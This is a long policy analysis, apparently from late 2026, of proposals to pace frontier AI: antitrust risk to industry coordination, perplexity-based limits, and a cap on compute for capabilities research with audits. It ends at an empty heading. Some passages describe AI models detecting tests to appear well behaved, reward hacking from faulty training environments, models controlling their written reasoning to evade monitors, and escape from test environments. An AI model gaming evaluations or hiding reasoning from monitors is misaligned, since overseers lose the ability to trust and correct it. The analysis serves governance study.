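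Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a race to the top, in which companies copy one another's safety measures to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is some evidence of such copying, but it is weaker evidence that companies would copy a slowdown, which is a much bigger sacrifice than giving outsiders access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence by joining that race in order to lead on safety.

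Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even an American slowdown would be too short, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China. He would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement during the pause, resuming slowly only if China seemed determined to race regardless. If he is right about how much time safety research needs, neither six weeks nor 90 days would make much difference by itself, though delays this short could help companies fix known security problems.

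### The antitrust obstacle

The table separates what four of the developers promised between July and early December, what they did, and what they only endorsed.

| Developer | Promised | Did | Only endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Accord; embedded evaluators; a 14-day wait | Admitted evaluators; postponed pre-training | Joint limits on pace; a legal wait of 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | The Accord; evaluators with employee-level access | Paused training twice; shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Pacing in general |
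| Google | The Accord | Worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to OpenAI | Amodei's proposal, through Hassabis |
| xAI | The Accord | No slowdown known | Amodei's argument, through Musk |

In every known slowdown in the table, one company acted alone. The developers had a legal as well as a commercial reason to do so, because American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the consumers accuse the companies of violating section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages.

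The complaint rests on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite the companies' statements to argue that the companies coordinated knowingly and deliberately. Amodei had written that competitors would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes this as a request to let them discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

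In public, Anthropic wanted legal protection for some kinds of coordination, while OpenAI was prepared to start without it. Both said their purpose was safety, and the plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Good motives may not be enough, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The defendants could still argue that a few supportive statements do not amount to an agreement, particularly since Musk named no limit in his reply that he would observe.

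The lawsuit was two days old when Stan described it, and no ruling is known. It could discourage coordination even if it fails. A company could most obviously make its restraint conditional on its rivals', as in the two-developer game, by announcing what it will do if they do the same. But the clearer the announcement, the more it resembles an offer. Companies may therefore prefer vague statements of support, which carry less legal risk but give their rivals less information.

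*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already described concern inside the leading developers that working together on safety would attract antitrust scrutiny, and noted that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on what was allowed. According to an article in Lawfare, a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

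Holland & Knight advises that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which shields some joint research, gives only partial protection. This makes sense because companies in a pacing agreement would be promising to do less research, not to do it together. The Accord doesn't remove the antitrust risk either, because a president cannot suspend an act of Congress by signing a voluntary pledge. Still, discussing safety standards at the Accord's meetings is probably less risky for companies than discussing limits on output.

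A law that imposed the same wait or limit on every leading developer would largely avoid this obstacle, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. Without such a law, a developer can still slow down alone, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. It can also publish its own measurements and let its rivals draw their own conclusions, as long as the companies do not agree on a response.

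### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules because they would protect it from competition. Shaping regulation to benefit one's own industry is known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the charge in October 2025, eleven months before Amodei's first essay. He accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

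Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say, and that the two sides genuinely disagree about the technology. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls its mission hypocritical because the company benefits from how it frames the problem. Amodei acknowledges in his essay that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, and says the company has tried to put prudence before profit.

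A company can sincerely believe in a rule and also profit from it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could afford the burdens Amodei proposes. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Anthropic has just raised $81 billion and can manage $200 million a year, but most start-ups could not.

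Unlike a costly audit, a limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leader first. Suppose developers agree not to exceed 100 on some measure of capability, and Anthropic is at 95 while a smaller rival is at 70. Anthropic can improve by only five points, but the rival can improve by 30 and catch up. The risk of capture is therefore greater for rules with high fixed costs than for such a limit. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by exempting small developers from the costly rules, much as California's SB 53 does with its revenue threshold.

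The American Conservative also questions whether the evaluators are independent. It says METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Although these ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong, they could matter a great deal for a shared metric, because OpenAI or Google would have to accept METR's measurement when it went against them. Developers could lower this risk by having a second evaluator with no links to any of them repeat the measurements.

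Companies and investors can also benefit from weak rules. In May 2026 the White House was considering an order that would have given the government 90 days to review new models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) relays an account that Trump delayed signing it after objections from the industry and from Sacks, who had already left his White House post. The order he eventually signed allowed 30 days.

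## OpenAI's proposal to set limits by perplexity

The White House Accord gave its signatories no shared measure. On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He published perplexity figures, which AI companies normally keep secret, for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, and asked developers to agree on limits tied to this measure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

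### From probabilities to a score

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. A model that was certain and right has a loss of zero. *Cross-entropy loss* is the average over all *N* tokens of a test text, and *perplexity* is its exponential:

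loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N), and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The losses are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is e^1.15 ≈ 3.2. The model predicted the text as well as if it had been choosing among about 3.2 equally likely tokens each time.

OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity. The company measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives OpenAI's figures and the perplexity calculated from each. The result at 0.76 comes from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

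| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability OpenAI ties to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | An upgraded model | A stream of answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
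| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | More transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

Small differences in loss add up over a text. GPT-4's loss is 0.08 nats per token lower than GPT-3.5's, or 8 nats lower over 100 tokens (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). GPT-4 therefore gives a typical 100-token passage a probability e^8, or about 3,000, times as high as GPT-3.5 does.

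### The limit and the milestone

Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw out abilities it already has. If he is right, a measure of how well a model predicts text tracks the source of surprising new abilities, no matter how much AI has automated the research. Such a measure also saturates more slowly than a benchmark.

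He wants an agreement soon because he thinks that, as early as 2027, AI could produce many fundamental advances in pre-training faster than methods for monitoring AI improve. The loss of OpenAI's models already fell steeply in 2026. Free Press Journal reports that the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

Davidmanheim quotes the proposal in full. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and on how to attack the safety case for each one (the argument that it is safe to use) before anyone uses it. He also proposes "common limits", which would work as follows:

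1. Developers set a first limit, based on "perplexity and other measurements".
2. They specify a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.
3. None of them crosses the limit until they have reached the milestone.
4. They go on to set successive limits within the same framework.

His example of a milestone is a successor to *chain-of-thought monitors*, which read the reasoning a model writes out before answering and look for signs of misbehaviour. He sets no figure for the first limit. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that the range 0.68–0.70 is an extrapolation of where new abilities may appear, not a proposed ceiling.

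Loss has advantages for this purpose. Developers can measure it throughout a training run and stop before they cross a limit, whereas most capability tests need a finished model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A limit on loss also accounts for efficiency gains, which a cap on training compute misses. If a better method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, the developer is just as close to the limit as before.

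### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of using perplexity, which Mint's *Explained* repeats. Developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't measure advances outside pre-training, above all in reasoning. And nobody knows the lowest loss that a model could achieve.

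It is hard to choose a limit because perplexity isn't linked to specific tasks. Even a vague threshold for biological weapons refers to a harm, but no one can say what becomes dangerous at 0.70. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and he writes of the next ones, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". This uncertainty is a decent argument for stopping at agreed points to examine what models can do, but it doesn't help decide where those points should be. Each company would therefore have an incentive to argue for a limit just beyond its own next model.

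Successive limits are even harder to set because the floor is unknown. Text is never fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. If the floor for OpenAI's test is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 0.07 of the 0.16 that can still be removed, or 44%. If the floor is 0.30, the same step removes only 15%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits might therefore allow a much bigger leap between the last two than between the first two, and developers wouldn't know beforehand.

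### Comparing one company's score with another's

The first problem is the *tokeniser*, the program that splits a text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models each predict the same text with a total loss of 1,000 nats. If one company's tokeniser splits the text into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 1.00 nats per token. If the other company's tokeniser splits it into 900 longer tokens, its model scores 1.11. The predictions are equally good, because both models gave the whole text the same probability, but the scores differ by 0.11, which is more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

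A company with long tokens would thus have more room under a common limit, and one with short tokens, such as Anthropic, would reach it early. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that the post was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for token length was not hard. Davidmanheim thought that people making a good-faith effort should not leave others to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

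The employees are right that the adjustment is easy. Evaluators can divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, because that number doesn't depend on the tokeniser. If the text takes up 4,000 bytes, both models score 0.25 nats per byte.

Scoring per byte only works if both companies use the same text, which is much harder to arrange. OpenAI can hardly give competitors its private code. Its models may also do well on that code partly because they trained on similar work by the same programmers. A public text would soon end up in training data. Models predict a text better after training on it, and this *contamination* would make a model look more advanced than it is, which helps a company on a leaderboard but would cause a false alarm under a limit.

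An outside evaluator could collect a new text for every test and keep it secret. But some texts are harder to predict than others, so the evaluator would have to run an older model on both the old text and the new one. If that model scored 0.25 on the old text and 0.27 on the new, the evaluator would raise a limit of 0.20 in proportion, to about 0.216. The evaluator would also need the version of each model from before later training, which companies seldom release. Someone would also have to choose the kind of text, and a test on code would bring a company that trains heavily on code closer to the limit than a test on novels or legal documents would.

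Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Scores for OpenAI's own models may not be fully comparable either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the figures don't correct for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser makes 5% fewer tokens from the same code, a model that would have scored 0.86 with the old one scores about 0.905, which hides most of its improvement on GPT-4's 0.91.

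Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. How much this shortage matters depends on numbers that aren't public. Suppose the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. The average over 10,000 independent tokens then has a standard error of 0.015, and a model with a true loss of 0.70 could easily score 0.68 or 0.72. With a million tokens, the standard error would be 0.0015, small enough for most purposes.

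### What a limit set in 2023 would have caught

OpenAI's curve shows that a limit on loss can miss large gains in capability. As Mowshowitz reads it, pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and could do far more. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from reasoning and other post-training, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

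Kaplan made the same point with figures. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives them. He compared the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The last column is based on a hypothetical agreement among developers in 2023, after GPT-4, not to go below a loss of 0.90.

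| Model | Loss | Capability score | Stopped by a limit of 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 | No |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | Yes |

The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o1 and o3, which were both more capable. A limit of 0.85 would have stopped none of the four. It apparently would not have stopped GPT-5.5 either, a 2026 model that Mowshowitz places close to GPT-4.5.

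Anthropic calculated these capability scores, and had already said it preferred capability tests to loss. The new tokeniser might also account for some of the apparent standstill after GPT-4. But it can't explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, which both came after the change. Pachocki himself says that reasoning drastically increased capability without lowering perplexity. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

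Pachocki could answer that GPT-4 already had a latent ability to reason, which OpenAI later drew out. If so, the developers should have set their limit at around 0.95, above GPT-4's score. That would have blocked GPT-4 and every later system built on a model that predicted as well. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before 2023, and nobody knew then how much ability further training could bring out in such a model.

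The metric fits 2026 better. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the abilities in mathematics and hacking that alarmed OpenAI appeared as the loss fell below 0.8. A limit at 0.80 would therefore have forced a stop at a sensible time. A limit on loss seems to work only when pre-training, rather than later training, is driving progress, and a company can shift its effort from one to the other.

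Pachocki allows for this by basing his limits on perplexity "and other measurements". The effect depends on how developers combine them. Suppose the 2023 agreement had set limits of 0.90 for loss and 140 for the capability score. If it had stopped any model that crossed either limit, it would have stopped o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. If it had stopped only models that crossed both, it would have stopped none of the three, because GPT-4.5 didn't cross the capability limit and o1 and o3 didn't cross the loss limit. Pachocki doesn't say which rule he has in mind.

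### Scoring badly on purpose

A company near a limit would want to raise its model's perplexity. Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who tracked the White House commitments, replied to Davidmanheim that a developer could surely do this while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Kaplan agrees that evading a limit this way would have almost no downside for the developer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

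One method is to make a model's predictions less confident. Suppose a model choosing between two possible tokens gives the likelier one a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its average loss is 0.325. If the developer flattens the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the loss rises to 0.362, although the model's best guess never changes. A proportional rise on OpenAI's scale would take a model from 0.69 to about 0.77, back out of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. Before scoring the model, an auditor could undo this by adjusting its probabilities to match how often it is right. A company that had quietly left out training data resembling the test would be harder to catch.

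Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most of the alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a known text. That seems fair, and the risk of sabotage is one more reason for an outsider to choose the text and keep it secret.

A company could also obey the limit honestly and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan thinks this may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. In reinforcement learning, models practise on simulated tasks called environments, and a model can learn from a faulty one to chase the score and ignore what the developer wanted. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and Kaplan cites evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

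He adds that Anthropic's larger models have looked better behaved. IT之家 reports that on an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. If size causes the improvement, a limit on pre-training could hold back the safer way to improve models. Kaplan concedes that the comparison is less reliable because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. The largest model may have the best score partly because it is better at appearing well behaved.

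### The replies, and Anthropic's own curve

Most early commenters welcomed the figures more warmly than the limits. Mowshowitz collected several of their responses. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example, and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, thanked the company for sharing the information and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz thought perplexity missed "at least half the picture" but was still highly useful.

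He called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. He said the scores didn't need to be comparable across companies at first, because the trend across each company's own models mattered most. He also complained that Anthropic had stated a preference for capability evaluations but had "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric".

Kaplan answered both points four days later, on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve, praised Pachocki's post as "a valuable contribution" and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Faisal (2026) writes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' curves can be compared only in shape, because each company uses its own data and units. Outsiders can see how quickly each company is improving, but not which one is ahead or which would reach a common limit first.

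Kaplan would keep loss as one of several measures. He also wants to track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His system would include outside auditors working inside the companies and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Anthropic had just adopted a short form of this waiting period. The combination covers the reasoning models that a limit on loss misses, but it brings back the disputes over benchmarks and research speed-ups that made OpenAI look for a simpler number. Kaplan's published summary also has no threshold that would oblige Anthropic to stop.

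He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. This puts them below the threshold in California's law, so even if loss is a flawed measure, training compute would have been no better at identifying these models.

### "Evolving limits" and an undefined milestone

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made Pachocki's idea something like company policy in the statement *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said that, used with other evaluations, it was the most promising basis for shared thresholds. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold.

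Altman and Brockman went further than Pachocki by calling for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Pachocki's limits are checkpoints, which developers pass once they can monitor their models well enough. Altman and Brockman want some limit to remain even if researchers build perfectly aligned AI, because something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. The limit could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. Perplexity is poorly suited to setting a limit relative to people because it only ranks models against one another, and no point on the scale marks human intelligence, let alone a safe distance above it.

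OpenAI says the test for passing the first threshold should focus on *monitorability*, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. The concern is well founded. Pachocki expects current ways of auditing models to get worse as models improve, and Kaplan agrees that stronger pre-trained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. He is more hopeful about separate monitoring models, which he thinks could track specific misconduct, such as escaping from a test environment, if developers improved them alongside the models they monitor.

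The two companies might therefore disagree about whether a given monitor was good enough, and the proposal offers no way to settle it. It does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes, citing Reuters. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, a strict milestone would turn the first limit into an indefinite halt, and companies would be under great pressure to accept a lenient milestone. A precise number for the limit would not help much, because companies would argue instead about the condition for crossing it.

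By early December no developer was known to have accepted a limit. Only OpenAI and Anthropic were known to have published their loss, and OpenAI had not said it would stop at any particular score unilaterally. Altman suggested that the signatories of the White House Accord discuss perplexity as part of their work on standards. Kaplan says companies could adopt the idea "individually", which might reduce the antitrust risk but would not remove it.

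Stein-Perlman has a more basic objection, which would apply even if everyone agreed on the text, the number and the milestone. A limit on models does not restrict research, so developers waiting at the limit would keep finding more efficient methods and could make a large jump once they were allowed past it. He would rather slow research by capping the computing power that companies may use.

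## The proposal to cap the compute spent on capabilities research

Less than a week before OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project described a cap of the kind Stein-Perlman prefers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power that goes into making its models more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers, monitor its models or study safety. The cap would cover experiments, which used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 but which the European rules on training compute mostly leave out.

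### From chip-hours to a published share

The company first logs every job on its AI chips in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). Each entry records who started the job, when, and on which type of chip. For research jobs, the log also lists the code and data, and identifies any AI agent that launched the job. For customer traffic, it records whether the conversation is used in training. If the company has promised not to keep a customer's data, it has no transcript to log.

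A new chip does far more work in an hour than an old one, so the company next converts all the hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion ratio can determine whether a company complies. Suppose it uses 100 new chips for capabilities research and 1,400 old ones for everything else. If a new chip counts as two old ones, the research takes 200 of 1,600 units, or 12.5%. If it counts as three, the research takes 300 of 1,700, or 17.6%. Both ratios could be defensible, because a new chip's advantage differs from task to task. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to publish their ratios.

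Staff and AI classifiers then sort the jobs into categories, and the company publishes each category's share, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor checks the result. The authors call these reports *verified compute allocation disclosures*. Neither of their two examples describes a real company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
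| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | About 1% |
| **Total for capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The paced company in the second column has the same chips but sells much more of their output, so it earns some revenue in return for slower research. This makes the cap easier to accept than a pause that leaves chips switched off. The company would still have to cut its research compute further to meet the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean use in their main estimate.

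### A delay of about a year

An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which AI improves itself and each improvement helps it find the next one faster. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They call this estimate rough, and say they published the plan quickly and are not very confident in any of its details. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and that governments should use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

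The length of the delay depends on how much the cap slows research and how close the explosion was when the cap took effect. Suppose research under the cap goes 40% as fast. If the explosion was eight months of research away, it would now take 20 months to arrive, a delay of a year. If it was four months away, it would take ten months, a delay of six months.

The AI Futures Project was more explicit about its assumptions in August, when it modelled a stricter plan in which companies spent 70% of their compute on customers, 25% on safety research and 5% on capabilities. It assumed that the limits would begin once AI had fully automated software engineering. It took the speed of progress without limits from the median forecasts of two of its own members. It also assumed that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly. The November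 plan starts on a fixed date and has a looser cap, so the August results do not apply to it.

All these estimates assume that an intelligence explosion is coming, which many people doubt. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the dispute. Naam and others argue that research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI's ability should speed up the next one by less. But METR guessed that AI was responsible for most, perhaps 80%, of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If the sceptics are right, a cap would still slow ordinary progress, but a promise of "a year's delay" would be meaningless because there would be no explosion to delay.

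### Where capabilities research ends

A company near its cap would gain a lot by classifying a project as safety research or customer service. Under Larsen and Dean's rule, compute counts towards the cap if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also makes models safer. This covers training, experiments with algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and running models inside the company to help with any of these.

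Their definitions of the exempt categories are looser. Non-capabilities research may have "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and running a model internally for safety work is exempt if it has no "significant" side effects on them. The authors concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot use exempt compute to greatly improve its models.

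Many real projects would fall between "any" and "significant". One example is a team that repairs faulty reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that Kaplan links to recent incidents at Anthropic. The repairs make a model less likely to misbehave, but better practice tasks probably also make it more capable. The strict rule would count all of the team's compute, while the looser wording would let the company argue that the gain in capability was small.

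Whether the compute for a test of hacking ability counts toward the cap depends on what the company does with the result. The compute is exempt if the company runs the test to decide which safeguards a finished model needs, but it counts if the company runs the same test every night to choose between two training methods. The computation is the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to find out who read the results and what they decided. A single run can also serve both purposes.

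Compute spent serving customers is exempt unless the company trains on the conversations or on paraphrases of them. A company that spends 51% of its compute serving customers and trains on one conversation in 25 would have to count about 2% of its compute towards its cap. But it might decide to train on conversations months after reporting them as ordinary service. Developers would have to agree on whether to correct the old report or count the compute in the new one.

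The strict rule is easier to enforce, but it could discourage valuable safety work. A company at its cap would have to give up an hour of training for every hour of research that improves both safety and capability, so it would be tempted to drop the research. The looser wording protects such research but gives companies more to argue about. Suppose a company reports 14% for capabilities and 11% for exempt research. If the auditor decides that a third of the exempt research should count, the capabilities figure rises to 17.7%, and the company has broken a 15% cap without hiding anything.

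Each report would describe a random sample of, for instance, 30 exempt projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If 10% of the exempt research was misclassified, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If only 2% was misclassified, the chance would be 45% for one report but 97% over six reports, or about three months. Random sampling would therefore be likely to find persistent misclassification, provided that readers can recognise it from the company's own description.

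The August plan avoids most of this dispute by requiring companies to publish their safety research. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would pay for the compute and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors would mainly check that the work had been published, which is much simpler than judging its purpose. However, companies would keep their best code and methods out of published experiments, so the research might apply less well to their strongest models. The AI Futures Project suggests first requiring about 5% of compute, with some redactions allowed, and raising the figure towards 25% if the arrangement works.

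### What an auditor could establish

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says auditors would have to confirm both that the computers they can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no other computers doing prohibited work. Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI needs both checks. Anthropic's 14-day wait is an example, since a company could use a new model for research on machines its auditor did not know about.

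Larsen and Dean do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about work done on computers outside the company and about misclassified research, partly because both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. On the proposal's website, also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), they claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even when companies have these reasons to cheat.

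They do not specify in their summary of this claim whether 6% means percentage points or a proportion of the reported figure. Percentage points seem more likely, because hidden or misclassified work is most naturally measured as a share of all the company's compute. A company that reported 15% could then be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. An auditor could be sure that the company was within the cap only if it reported 9% or less. If 6% is a proportion, the true figure behind a report of 15% is at most 15.9%, and a report of about 14.2% would be low enough.

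The difference between 21% and 15% of compute matters less for the slowdown than for trust between rivals. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of compute to 21% is still a threefold reduction, compared with 4.4-fold for a cut to 15%. But a developer that has cut its own research to 15% may not want to keep to the commitment if its competitor could be doing 40% more and still pass the audit.

Physical measurement could help auditors detect some undeclared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current a GPU drew while idle, training a model or answering queries. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work (idling and answering queries) and tested whether it could detect training. It detected all 188 episodes in which training was mixed with declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm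 in 8.8 hours.

That is impressive for a method that needs no examples of cheating, but one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. Auditors could monitor a small sample of chips or require repeated alarms before acting. The method also relies on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that if an operator trains a model while making that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. Readings from a current sensor can't settle the classification dispute, because safety researchers also train models and capabilities research includes a lot of ordinary querying.

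Larsen and Dean also want misreporting to carry a legal risk. They suggest that a company first include the disclosures in its framework under California's SB 53, and later make them in financial reports or under a regulation with serious penalties. They expect executives who might be liable for a false figure to check it more carefully themselves. This would help most with hidden computers and false logs. A company that had used the looser definition of capabilities research could still say it believed its figure.

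### Growth under a constant share

A cap set as a share of a company's compute lets capabilities research grow as the company adds chips. Suppose a company has 1 million equally fast chips and cuts capabilities research from 66% to 15% of them, or from 660,000 chips to 150,000. Once it owns 4.4 million chips, 15% is again 660,000. This takes about 26 months if its stock of chips doubles every year, or about 16 months if it triples. The examples also count idle machines in the total, so a company could increase its research as soon as new chips arrived, before switching them on.

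A cap on the share of compute spent on research therefore favours companies that already have many chips and customers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead proposes a hard cap on the total compute used for research. That would stop research compute from growing, but companies would have to negotiate the number and would probably want to revise it often. Capping the share has the practical advantage that companies of different sizes can adopt the same limit.

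In August, the AI Futures Project acknowledged another weakness of a constant share. Most of the extra time would come while AI was still relatively weak, but a slowdown is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help more with safety research. The group suggested adjusting the shares as measured capability rises, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would go further and ask companies to move resources away from the riskiest research only after AI had passed a danger threshold. Both approaches avoid slowing research needlessly, but they bring back the arguments about measuring capability that a compute share was meant to avoid.

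Efficiency gains would continue under this cap, as they would under a cap on training compute. The AI Futures Project concedes that even a rule requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers would not stop people from making models cheaper to run.

Even so, a cap on research handles efficiency gains better than a limit on finished models. Stein-Perlman objected that unused improvements would pile up under OpenAI's perplexity limits. Lifland calls such a stock a "software overhang" and adds that others could steal it. Developers find many of these improvements by running experiments, so a cap on compute for experiments slows the build-up.

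### Secrets and outsiders

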